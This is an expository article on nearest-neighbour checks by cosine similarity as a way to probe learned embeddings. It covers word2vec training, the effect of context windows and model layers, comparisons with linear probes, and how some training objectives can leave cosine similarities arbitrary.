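# Nearest-neighbour retrieval by cosine similarity as a test of what learned embeddings encode

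## What a nearest-neighbour check does

An embedding is the vector of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model assigns to an item such as a word, an image, a footballer or a pass. The numbers rarely mean anything individually, so people who want to know what an embedding captures usually compare it with other embeddings. A nearest-neighbour check is the simplest such comparison. Someone picks an item, finds the items whose vectors point in the most similar direction, and looks for what they have in common. If a left back's nearest neighbours are mostly other left backs, the vectors presumably encode something about position.

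### Where the numbers come from

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain the origin of embeddings with word2vec, a software package from 2013 that learns word vectors from running text. Word2vec starts by giving every word in the vocabulary a random vector. It then works through a large body of text and, at each word, trains a classifier to tell the words that really stand nearby from words drawn at random. In the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam", the word *jam* is a real neighbour of *apricot*, while *aardvark* might come up as a random one. The score for a pair is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results), and a function σ squeezes that score into a probability between 0 and 1. After each guess the program shifts the vector w of *apricot*:

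w ← w + η [ (1 − σ(c · w)) c − Σ σ(n · w) n ]

Here c is the vector of the real neighbour, n runs over the vectors of the random words, and η is a small step size. Both c and n come from a second table, which holds the vectors for words as neighbours. The first term pulls *apricot* towards *jam*, and pulls harder when the classifier gave the pair a lower probability. The second term pushes *apricot* away from *aardvark*. The rule doesn't refer to meaning, and *apricot* and *peach* end up close together because the same surrounding words keep pulling both in the same direction.

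Word2vec produces static vectors, one fixed vector per word, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a river bank or a savings bank. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also start with a table of fixed vectors, but their layers then mix in information from the surrounding items to produce a contextual vector for each occurrence of a word. *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2019) applied the check to contextual vectors, treating each occurrence as a separate item, and two occurrences of "deregulation" had different neighbours.

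### Measuring similarity of direction

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The length ‖a‖ of a vector a is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Cosine similarity in two dimensions can be worked out by hand. Let the query be q = (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and let the candidates be A = (1, 1), B = (12, 5) and C = (4, −3). For A, the dot product is 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7 and the length is √2, or about 1.41, so the cosine is 7 / (5 × 1.41) = 0.99. For B, the dot product is 36 + 20 = 56 and the length is 13, so the cosine is 56 / 65 = 0.86. For C, the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is also 0.

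| Candidate | Dot product with q | Distance from q | Cosine with q | Squared distance once all vectors have length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1) | 7 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| B = (12, 5) | 56 | 9.06 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| C = (4, −3) | 0 | 7.07 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Cosine similarity ranks the candidates in the order A, B, C. The dot product ranks B first only because B is long. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance ranks C ahead of B, although C is at right angles to the query and B points in roughly the same direction as the query.

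These disagreements vanish if every vector is first divided by its own length. For vectors of length one,

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a · b = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

so the distance falls whenever the cosine rises, and the two measures always give the same order. The dot product of such vectors simply is the cosine. In practice this means that a search library which offers only Euclidean distance will still return the cosine neighbours, provided the user rescales the vectors beforehand.

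Whether a vector's length should count depends on what it reflects. Google notes in its course material on similarity measures that items which appear very often in the training data, such as popular YouTube videos, tend to get long vectors, so the dot product can favour them. Cosine similarity removes this effect, but it is not reliable for every set of vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that some training methods determine the dot products but leave the cosines arbitrary.

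### The check, step by step

In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) ran the whole procedure on vision models trained on images without captions or labels. They tested whether such models arrange printed words by meaning or only by appearance.

1. Choose the query, and settle which vector stands for it. One of their queries was "germany". They printed the word on 96 background photographs, subtracted the embedding of a matching picture with a scrambled patch in place of the letters, averaged the differences, and then subtracted the mean over the whole vocabulary.
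2. Fix the candidate pool, the set of items from which neighbours may come. Theirs held the 1,560 other words, names and made-up words in the vocabulary. An item outside the pool cannot turn up as a neighbour, however similar its vector.
3. Compute the cosine of the query with every candidate, sort, and keep the k highest. For "germany" in DINOv3-H, one of the two largest models of the DINOv3 family, the list began with berlin (0.87), vienna (0.62) and edelweiss (0.57).
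4. Read off what the neighbours share, preferably against an answer chosen in advance. Gjølbye and colleagues had named the capital as the correct answer for each of 60 countries. In DINOv3-H, 60% of the countries had their capital among the ten nearest neighbours, against 0.6% by chance and 1.7% in an untrained network.

The last step is the easiest to get wrong. For the query "petrol", the same model's three nearest neighbours were gasoline (0.68), patrol (0.46) and patio (0.29). Over all 150 synonym pairs, the synonym reached the top ten only 6% of the time, which is above chance but much less often than someone who saw only the "petrol" list might expect. The second and third neighbours resemble "petrol" in spelling, so even this short list mixes similarity of meaning with similarity of spelling.

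A cosine can mix different kinds of similarity because it is a sum of contributions from each axis. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, rotated a set of word vectors so that many axes had a recognisable theme, then calculated how much each axis contributed to each cosine. *Ultraviolet* and *light* had a cosine of 0.485, of which an axis for spectra contributed 0.296. *Ultraviolet* and *spacecraft* had a cosine of 0.260, of which an axis for space contributed 0.155. Both words could therefore appear in a neighbour list for *ultraviolet* for unrelated reasons, and the total cosines would not show this. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, describe the same problem for whole texts, where a high score may reflect similar meaning, looser relatedness,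 relevance to a query or only shared wording.

The practice of reading neighbour lists comes from research on word vectors, where researchers have long used a small table of neighbours to take a first look at new embeddings. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce one for GloVe, a method from 2014, in which the words closest to *frog* are *frogs*, *toad*, *litoria*, *leptodactylidae*, *rana*, *lizard* and *eleutherodactylus*. *Second-Order Word Embeddings from Nearest Neighbor Topological Features* (2017) lists the ten words nearest to *zucchini* in each of three training runs. *Characterizing the impact of geometric properties of word embeddings on task performance* (2019) mentions in passing the common use of neighbourhoods as a proxy for semantic information.

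### Role, identity and context in one football player

Neighbours usually share one of three kinds of similarity, which are easier to separate in football than in language. In *Modeling Matches as Language*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) built ScoutGPT, a transformer that predicts the next event in a match as a language model predicts the next word. Its input has separate entries for each player's position, each player's ID number, the two teams and the state of the match.

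ScoutGPT's data includes Jinsu Kim, a left back in South Korea's K League. Left back is his role, a function that other players can also fill and that he could give up for another. His identity distinguishes him from every other left back in the league. His context is whatever surrounds him at a given moment, which for ScoutGPT means his team, the other 21 players on the pitch, the period and minute, the score and the cards. The same division applies to a sentence. In "the nurse thanked the pilot", being the subject is a role, being the word *nurse* is an identity, and the rest of the sentence is context.

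Role, identity and context would each give Kim a different list of neighbours. If role dominated his vector, the list would contain left backs from other clubs. If identity dominated, and the pool had a separate vector for each player in each season, his nearest neighbours would be his own vectors from other seasons. If context dominated, the list would contain his team-mates, including the goalkeeper. Real lists usually mix these kinds of neighbour. We can't separate the three influences for a player who has spent his whole career at left back for one club, because none of them ever varies without the others.

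Hong and colleagues ran into this kind of mixing when they designed ScoutGPT. They left player IDs out of what the model predicts because training on them shaped the player vectors more by team than by playing style. Yang, Memmert and Klemp-Weins (2026), in *A Universal Dense Football Event Representation Based on TabTransformer*, went further and removed player and team identifiers from the data before training. They represent a player by the average of his event vectors, so only players' actions on the pitch and the circumstances of those actions can make them neighbours.

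The choice between static and contextual vectors also affects which neighbours the check finds. Kim's row in ScoutGPT's table is the same in every match, so the current score cannot affect its neighbours. The later layers compute vectors for him that can change with the score, so their neighbours can change too.

### What a list of neighbours can support

Suppose that Kim's ten nearest neighbours are nearly all left backs. Someone might cite the list in support of three different claims.

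The most modest claim is that Kim's vector encodes his position. The list of nearest neighbours is directly relevant to this claim because it describes where the vectors lie. Supporting the claim still requires comparing the list with chance and checking that something correlated with position, such as the part of the pitch where a player receives the ball, does not explain the result equally well.

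The list of neighbours gives no direct evidence for the stronger claim that the model uses the position it has encoded, for instance to predict Kim's next pass. The analyst ranks the neighbours, and the model may never compare Kim's vector with that of another left back. The model multiplies the vector by learned weights, which can amplify one direction and cancel another. If the model also receives the position as a separate input, it can use that and ignore any trace of position in the player's vector. Hong and colleagues had a related concern, so they hid the role entries during event prediction to prevent role from acting as a shortcut. Evidence of use has to come from the model's output, and it can contradict the geometry. In the vision-language models of *Cosine Misleads* (2026), cosine showed how closely an internal vector matched its target, but that vector did not carry the answer.

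The third claim is that the finding would also hold for players who arrived after training, for another league, or for a team that plays its left backs in midfield. A nearest-neighbour list drawn from one pool of players in one setting contains no such cases, so it cannot test this claim.

Published work differs in how far it goes beyond the first claim. Gjølbye and colleagues go little further. They write that their evidence concerns representations rather than downstream behaviour, and that their experiments do not show a model following printed instructions. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) goes further. It looks up the neighbours of words for human values, takes them as a hint of how a model grasps those words, and suggests that they could indicate how strongly or weakly a system tends to align with the values. Some of the vectors come from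 Latent Semantic Analysis, an older method based on word counts. Even with vectors from the language model itself, inferring how a system will act from a word's neighbours would require evidence about the system's actions.

### How a trained probe differs

A trained probe is another way to test whether embeddings encode a property. Someone labels a set of items, trains a small classifier to predict the label from the embedding, and scores it on held-out items. The classifier can learn to rely on one direction and ignore all the others, whereas cosine similarity counts every coordinate. For example, suppose players' embeddings have 100 coordinates, each either +1 or −1, and only one records whether a player is left-footed. The cosine of two players is 0.02 higher if they agree on that coordinate than if they disagree, while chance agreement among the other 99 typically moves it by about 0.1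 in either direction. Footedness will therefore hardly show in the neighbour lists, but a probe that reads that one coordinate will be right every time.

Real models show the same gap. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, tried to tell which character was which from the internal vectors of three chat models playing 30 characters. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that a correct example ranks above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the same vectors, linear probes scored 0.73 to 0.97 and cosine neighbours scored 0.56 to 0.77. The gap was much smaller for the sentiment of single sentences, at 0.03 to 0.09, so its size depends on the material.

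A neighbour check that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. A successful probe can also mislead, because the information it finds may be marginal. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), a linear probe recovered two underlying variables almost perfectly from a network with random, untrained weights, although those variables accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the network's vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe does not prove a property is absent either, since the information may be present in a form that only a more complex decoder can extract.

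## Choosing the vectors: how training decides what neighbours share

The choice of which vectors to compare largely determines what the neighbours can have in common. Vectors end up close together when closeness helps with the model's training task. Training word vectors to predict the five words on either side of each word puts *Hogwarts* near *Dumbledore* and *Snape*. Running the same algorithm on the same text, but with grammatical relations in place of nearby words, puts it near other schools.

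### Why words with similar contexts get similar vectors

The algorithm in question is skip-gram with negative sampling, the part of word2vec behind the *apricot* example. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, write out the objective that its pulls and pushes serve. Let D be the set of real pairs (w, c), in which c stands within a fixed number of places of w. For each real pair, the program draws n random contexts for the same word, with frequent contexts more likely to come up, and these pairs form the set D′. With v_w for the word's vector, v_c for the context's vector from the second table and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), training tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

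Σ_D log σ(v_w · v_c) + Σ_D′ log σ(−v_w · v_c)

Without the random pairs, the algorithm could reach a near-perfect score by giving every word and every context the same long vector.

To see why *apricot* and *peach* end up close, hold the context vectors fixed and take only the terms that involve one word w. Divided by the number of real pairs that contain w, they come on average to

Σ_c p(c|w) log σ(v_w · v_c) + n Σ_c q(c) log σ(−v_w · v_c)

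Here p(c|w) is the share of w's contexts that are c, and q(c) is the chance of drawing c at random. Since q and the context vectors are the same for every word, two words with identical p would have the same best vector. Whether the two words ever occur together hardly matters, because it affects only one of the many entries in each word's p.

If the vectors had enough coordinates to fit every pair separately, the best dot product would be log [p(c|w) / (n q(c))]. If *ripe* makes up 2% of the contexts of both *apricot* and *peach*, and 0.1% of random draws, with 15 draws per real pair, both words get a dot product of log (0.02 / 0.015), or about 0.29, with the vector for *ripe*. The argument holds only approximately, because real embeddings represent tens of thousands of contexts with a few hundred coordinates, and real words have similar contexts rather than identical ones. Levy and Goldberg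 wrote that they had not found a formal proof for the full algorithm, which also adjusts the context vectors.

*Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (Chen, Yun and colleagues, 2022) uses a different method, which directly pulls together the vectors of words that occur within four places of each other, under a constraint that stops all the vectors from collapsing to one point. In the paper's Wikipedia text, *American* and *population* often occur with *raccoon*, yet neither is close to it in the embedding. *Squirrels*, *rabbits* and *wolves* are close to it, although they rarely occur with it. *American* also appears in many passages that have nothing to do with raccoons, and those pull its vector elsewhere.

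Comparing vectors across word2vec's two tables can still find words that occur together. In *A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking*, Mitra, Nalisnick and colleagues (2016) trained word2vec on about 619 million Bing queries and kept both tables. They used its other algorithm, CBOW, which predicts a word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors. Within the table that word2vec normally outputs, the nearest neighbours of *yale* were *harvard*, *nyu*, *cornell*, *tulane* and *tufts*. When they compared the same *yale* vector with the other table, the nearest neighbours were *faculty*, *alumni*, *orientation*, *haven* and *graduate*. Word2vec discards the second table by default, so most published lists resemble the first one, but anyone who trains their own vectors should check which table they have loaded.

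### Changing only the contexts

Skip-gram contexts don't have to be nearby words, which let Levy and Goldberg cleanly compare different kinds of context. They trained 300-dimensional vectors on English Wikipedia three times, with 15 random contexts for each real one. One run used the five words on each side of a word as its contexts, another used the two words on each side, and the third used the word's grammatical relations, which they extracted with a parser.

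Their example sentence is "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope". A window of two gives *discovers* the contexts *Australian*, *scientist*, *star* and *with*. It misses *telescope*, the instrument of the discovery, and includes *Australian*, which has no direct relation to the verb. The parser gives *discovers* the contexts *scientist* as subject, *star* as object and *telescope* through *with*. With the window, *scientist* and *star* also share the context *discovers*, which draws their vectors together. The parser's labels remove this shared context, because *scientist* has "subject of *discovers*" and *star* has "object of *discovers*", which the algorithm treats as unrelated.

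The five nearest neighbours by cosine were:

| Query | Window of five | Window of two | Grammatical relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| batman | nightwing, aquaman, catwoman, superman, manhunter | superman, superboy, aquaman, catwoman, batgirl | superman, superboy, supergirl, catwoman, aquaman |
| hogwarts | dumbledore, hallows, half-blood, malfoy, snape | evernight, sunnydale, garderobe, blandings, collinwood | sunnydale, collinwood, calarts, greendale, millfield |
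| turing | nondeterministic, non-deterministic, computability, deterministic, finite-state | non-deterministic, finite-state, nondeterministic, buchi, primality | pauling, hotelling, heting, lessing, hamming |

For *hogwarts*, the wide window returns characters and title words from the Harry Potter books, the narrow window returns mostly fictional places, and the grammatical contexts return mostly schools. The neighbours of *turing* change from terms in the theory of computation to the surnames of scientists. The neighbours of *batman* barely change, and Levy and Goldberg report the same for many other words. Comic-book heroes share both a topic and a function, so a query like *batman* cannot show which the vectors capture.

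A wide context window picks up words related to a passage's topic. The five words on either side of *Hogwarts* or *Dumbledore* will often include a wizard or a spell, so the two words have similar contexts even though one is a school and the other its headmaster. Contexts based on grammatical relations instead reflect the positions a word can fill in a sentence. Levy and Goldberg kept the table of context vectors and looked up which contexts had the highest dot product with each word. For *hogwarts*, these came from phrases such as "students at", "educated at" and "learned at", which fit schools but not headmasters. For *batman*, they were mostly other heroes joined to it by *and* or *or*, which people tend to use to join things of the same kind. This lookup takes very little computation if the context table has been kept.

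Grammatical contexts also introduce errors. All five neighbours of *turing* end in *-ing*, which Levy and Goldberg say may be due to mistakes by the software that labelled parts of speech. Mathematicians whose names have other endings appear further down the list.

To check that the pattern held beyond a few chosen words, they used cosine to rank a standard set of word pairs, some similar in kind and others only related in topic. The grammatical vectors were best at placing the similar pairs above the related ones, followed by those from the window of two and then the window of five. A second set of pairs showed the same trend. However, the grammatical vectors did much worse on analogy questions.

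Some settings change the window indirectly. Word2vec has an option that deletes many occurrences of frequent words before it forms the windows, so a window of five covers more of the original text. Levy and Goldberg found that this made the neighbours more topical.

### How much the window matters

Hershcovich, Toledo and colleagues (2019), in *Syntactic Interchangeability in Word Embedding Models*, measured the effect of window size by training vectors on English Wikipedia with every window size from 1 to 15. Their queries were 6,407 words that a dictionary lists only as nouns, 2,784 listed only as adjectives and 1,460 listed only as verbs. They counted how many of each query's ten nearest neighbours had the same part of speech as the query.

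| Queries | Skip-gram, window 1 | Skip-gram, window 15 | CBOW, window 1 | CBOW, window 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 78% | 66% | 79% | 70% |
| Adjectives | 66% | 39% | 72% | 48% |
| Verbs | 51% | 41% | 55% | 41% |

The share fell steadily as the window grew, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96. Adjectives changed most. With a window of 15, most neighbours of a typical adjective were not adjectives. A researcher who used such vectors to test whether a model groups words by grammatical function might therefore wrongly blame the model.

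Part of speech is a coarse measure of function. *Hogwarts*, *Dumbledore* and *Sunnydale* are all nouns, so the change from characters to schools would not show up in these percentages.

No window size is best for every model and test set. When Hershcovich and colleagues compared cosines with human ratings of word pairs, widening the window from 2 to 15 improved CBOW on nearly every test set. For skip-gram, it made little difference on most sets but lowered the correlation by 20% and 30% on the two sets designed to pair words of the same part of speech. Shared context may also explain why training ScoutGPT to predict player IDs grouped its player vectors by team, since team-mates appear in the same matches.

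### One vector for several senses

A static vector has to represent every sense of a word. *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space* (Neelakantan, Shankar et al., 2015) describes the vector for *plant* as roughly an average over its uses in biology, manufacturing and power generation. Because *pollen* and *refinery* are both close to *plant*, they are also pulled towards each other.

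Ordinary skip-gram gave *plants*, *flowering*, *weed*, *fungus* and *biomass* as neighbours of *plant*, and none related to factories. This can happen when one sense is much more common than the other. Suppose the botanical and industrial senses point in directions at right angles, and 80% of occurrences are botanical. The average is then 0.8 of the botanical direction plus 0.2 of the industrial one, and its length is √(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.82. Its cosine is 0.97 with the botanical direction and only 0.24 with the industrial one. A word that points exactly in the industrial direction would rank below any word whose cosine with the botanical direction is more than 0.25. The industrial sense is therefore part of the vector but may not appear among the first hundred neighbours.

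Neelakantan and colleagues gave each word several vectors instead. At each occurrence, their program averages the vectors of the surrounding words, finds the sense whose past contexts are most similar to that average, and updates only that sense's vector. With three senses per word, *plant* split into these lists:

- *plants*, *tubers*, *soil*, *seed*, *biomass*
- *refinery*, *reactor*, *coal-fired*, *factory*, *smelter*
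- names of plant families, such as *asteraceae* and *fabaceae*

The industrial sense is now obvious. The list of plant families looks more like a style of writing about botany than a separate meaning. Fixing the number of senses in advance risks this kind of split. A variant that set the number of senses automatically also separated power stations from factories.

### Which layer to use

Contextual vectors avoid this averaging because each occurrence of *plant* gets its own vector. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a new vector for each token at every layer, so the analyst has to choose which layer to use.

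The choice of layer can change a text's whole list of neighbours. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open-weight models and found each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer. For a text about ice climbing, layers 10 and 30 of Llama-3.1-8B had no neighbours in common. Neither list was noise, since layer 10 shared seven of its ten neighbours with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, another company's model, and layer 30 shared six with Gemma's layer 40. Across all pairs of models, layers at similar relative depths agreed more than other layers did. Further training can also change the neighbours. On prompts that contained instructions, Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version agreed much less in their late layers than in their early ones, so a published list should name the exact version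 of the model as well as the layer.

Agreement between models shows that the neighbours share something, but not what. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) partly answer this for single words in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. They gave Qwen3-8B sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut off at a noun, and compared the vectors of those final nouns. If a noun ended 20 passages, they counted how many of the 19 nearest neighbours of each occurrence were the same noun. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of them were. In the final layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the sets with the largest number of different nouns, which is still far above chance.

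The neighbours of a contextual vector from the early or middle layers thus mostly show which word it represents. They can still be informative about the meaning of a word such as *plant* if one checks which of its occurrences rank highest. To find out which other words resemble *plant*, the analyst has to exclude its other occurrences from the candidate pool.

Word senses seem to be most distinct in a language model's middle layers. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the vectors of ambiguous words such as *mouse* in two sentences with different senses. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance (one minus the cosine) was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 0.48 to 0.55 and fell back to 0.48, and GPT-2 Small also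 peaked in the middle. The models' next-word predictions, however, grew further apart through the layers and differed most at the end. A neighbour check on the last layers could therefore understate how well a model distinguishes senses. The study selected sentence pairs with clearly different predictions, which partly explains how large the difference in predictions was, but not why the cosine distances shrink in the late layers.

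In the late layers, token vectors that point in similar directions tend to produce similar predictions. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the angles between token vectors from ordinary passages with the differences between the models' predictions. For differing tokens, the two were uncorrelated in early layers and clearly positively correlated in roughly the last third.

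This is compatible with Scott and colleagues' finding that late vectors moved together while predictions moved apart. Haim and McNamee compared many pairs within one layer, whereas Scott and colleagues followed the same pairs from layer to layer. All the angles can shrink in the late layers while the pairs with the most similar predictions still have the smallest angles.

The middle layers are a sensible starting point for questions about word sense, and the last third for questions about what the model is about to predict. The peak layer varies between models, so it is safer to show results for every layer, as *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) does. This also makes it harder to pick the most flattering layer afterwards. Query and candidates should come from the same layer, because a token's vector changes between layers. *OrthoRank* (2025) found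 low cosines between early and final vectors of the same token in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B.

### Which token, and whether to average

Most current language models are decoders, which compute each token's vector from that token and the ones before it. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the vector for *bank* therefore cannot reflect the later word *river*. Scott and colleagues use this sentence in one of their example pairs, so the distance between that pair's two vectors for *bank* must come from the words before it, which don't show which sense is meant. Other examples, such as "wireless mouse", do not have this problem. Putting the informative words first avoids it, as does using an encoder, which also uses the words that come after.

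For a whole text, the last token is an obvious candidate because it is the only one that follows all the others. It is also the position from which a decoder predicts the next token. But its vector can reflect how a text ends more than what the text is about. Many of the puzzling neighbours that Wolfram and Schein found for their ice-climbing text at layer 10 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Haim and McNamee made sure that every passage ended in a full stop, so that differences between the final vectors could come only from the preceding words. Adding the same closing token to every text is an easy way to do this.

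Averaging over all the tokens makes the result depend less on the ending, but it blends the parts of a text just as a static vector blends a word's senses. Averaging all the occurrences of *plant* would largely bring back the problem that contextual vectors were meant to solve. Averaging makes sense when the question is about a word's or player's typical use and the analyst isn't looking for a few different uses.

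Long vectors count for more than short ones in an average, so Mitra and colleagues scaled each word vector to length one before averaging a document, partly to limit the influence of frequent words. If every text begins with the same start marker, it is usually better to leave that marker out of the average. A decoder gives it the same vector each time because nothing comes before it, so including it adds a shared component to every average, which tends to make unrelated texts look more alike.

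### Tracing a neighbourhood to its training sentences

The training task explains in general why neighbours resemble each other. Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, tried to identify the particular sentences responsible. An influence function estimates how a result would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. For a word e and a training example z, they computed

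influence = −∇M(e)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the skip-gram loss, which training minimises, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. −H⁻¹∇L(z) approximates how the model's parameters would shift if z were given more weight. M(e) is the squared difference between the word's vector at the start and end of training, so the product estimates how much z contributed to moving the vector to its final position.

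Silva and colleagues applied this to vectors trained on more than 2,000 plot summaries from science fiction series. *Doctor* was near names from *Doctor Who*, such as *Donna*, *Rory* and *Gallifrey*. The sentences that reinforced this position included one in which the Doctor scans a house with his sonic screwdriver. Those that would have moved the word away mentioned Doctor Zoidberg from *Futurama* and Doctor Bashir from *Star Trek*. *Kirk* was near *Janeway* and *beams*, and the sentences reinforcing its position came from the original *Star Trek*. *Dooku*, a *Star Wars* villain, was near *exploits*, *confrontation* and *fighters*. Silva and colleagues call this a group of villains, although those three words only loosely fit that description.

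The examples are plausible, but Silva and colleagues did not retrain the word vectors without the selected sentences to see whether the neighbours changed. They did run that kind of check on a small artificial dataset with three clusters, where the correlation between estimated and actual influence exceeded 0.8 for all the points in one cluster but for only 52% and 44% of the points in the other two. M also measures only how far a word moved. The other words were moving too, so M does not show which of them ended up beside it.

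The method requires the full training data, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial language model. It can also return sentences with no visible connection to the result. When Silva and colleagues looked for the sources of a racial bias in another set of word vectors, two of the most influential sentences were about hatred of Jews and of Muslims. Neither mentioned any of the names in the bias test, so a search for sentences containing both the query and its neighbour would have missed them. The African-American names in the test were closer to religious terms than the European-American names were, which offered an indirect explanation.

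### Reading the list

Anyone running or judging a neighbour check should interpret the list in light of the training task and the choice of vector. If the training contexts carried grammatical labels, the training rewarded similarity between words that share a function, so finding such words as neighbours tells us little new. Schools around *Hogwarts* would be more surprising in vectors trained on a window of five. Levy and Goldberg obtained a list of schools from the same Wikipedia text by changing only the contexts, so the absence of schools from the window-based list does not mean that the text lacks the information.

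## Checking whether cosine similarity suits the vectors

A model can predict well even when the cosines between its vectors are arbitrary. This can happen when training constrains only the dot products between two tables of vectors, such as users and items, and someone later compares vectors within one table.

### Similarities that training leaves undetermined

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus derive the problem for a simple recommender system. Let X be a table of who consumed what, with a row for each of n users and a column for each of m items. The model learns two m × k matrices, A and B, so that XABᵀ approximates X. The rows of B are the item vectors, the rows of XA are the user vectors, and the predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their vectors.

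Training adds a penalty on large values, known as regularisation, so that the model doesn't fit noise. One version penalises the product of the two matrices. Training then minimises

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries of a matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Now take any diagonal matrix D with positive entries, and replace A by AD and B by BD⁻¹. This stretches each dimension of the user vectors by some factor and shrinks the same dimension of the item vectors by the same factor. The product does not change:

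(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ

Since A and B enter the formula only through ABᵀ, the predictions and the penalty both stay exactly as they were. The cosine between items i and j, with item vectors b_i and b_j as rows of B, becomes

b_i D⁻² b_jᵀ / (‖b_i D⁻¹‖ ‖b_j D⁻¹‖)

and here D does not cancel. The cosine depends on a scaling that the training objective gives no reason to prefer.

Rescaling dimensions can change an item's nearest neighbour, even with only three items in two dimensions. Let the items be p = (1, 1), q = (1, 0.2) and r = (0.1, 1), and let a user's vector be (2, 1). We multiply the second dimension of every item by 3 and divide the user's by 3.

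| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted scores for p, q and r | 3, 2.2, 1.2 | 3, 2.2, 1.2 |
| Cosine of p and q | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Cosine of p and r | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The nearest neighbour of p changes from q to r, although the user would get the same recommendations. Replacing cosine similarity with the dot product doesn't help, because the dot product of two items also contains D⁻², and only the user–item dot products stay fixed.

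A different penalty removes the ambiguity. Suppose that training minimises

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

so that it penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately. If one dimension contributes α to the user penalty and β to the item penalty, stretching it by d changes the total to αd² + β/d². This is smallest when d² = √(β/α), so training settles on one scale for each dimension. Rotating all the vectors together still changes nothing in the objective, but rotation doesn't change cosines either, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity in practice. They also note that the penalty on the product is equivalent, in linear models, to randomly hiding some of the inputs during training, and that earlier work found it to give better predictions on held-out data. A developer could therefore have good reasons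 to choose the version with arbitrary cosines.

In the most extreme case, the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items. The item matrix is then an orthogonal matrix, whose rows are all at right angles to each other, multiplied by a diagonal matrix. If D cancels the diagonal matrix, every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. Another choice of D gives the same predictions but quite different cosines.

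To see what happens with fewer dimensions, Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and trained 50-dimensional vectors. They drew heat maps of the item–item cosines for three moderate choices of D and for the separate penalties. The maps looked very different, and a less reasonable D could have made them differ even more. Steck and colleagues compared the maps by eye, so the simulation doesn't measure how many neighbours would change.

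They suggest three remedies. The first is to train the model using cosine similarity itself. The second is to compare users by their rows in the predicted table XABᵀ instead of by their embeddings, because D cancels in that table. By the same logic, items can be compared by their columns. The third is to reduce the influence of popularity before or during training, for example by standardising the data. That may well improve the similarities, but it doesn't determine D.

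### How far the problem extends

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because different layers are often regularised differently.

Part of the argument also applies to word vectors, where it was made earlier. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, showed that Latent Semantic Analysis, word2vec and GloVe determine the word vectors only up to multiplication by an invertible matrix, which can mix dimensions as well as stretch them. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) explains this for skip-gram with negative sampling. The objective contains the vectors only as dot products v_w · v_c, so multiplying every word vector by M and every context vector by the transposed inverse of M leaves it unchanged. Rotations and uniform scaling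 preserve cosines, but Carrington and colleagues count d(d + 1)/2 − 1 remaining independent ways to change the cosines of d-dimensional vectors, which is 45,149 for 300 dimensions.

Word2vec's neighbour lists make sense partly because two words with the same contexts get the same vector, and multiplying both by the same matrix keeps them identical. Very close neighbours are therefore fairly safe unless the distortion is severe, but the order of moderately similar words is much less so. Training also tends towards some of the equivalent scalings more than others, because it starts from small random vectors and takes small steps. Retraining with a new random start is a useful check, but the runs could agree simply because training tends towards the same scalings each time.

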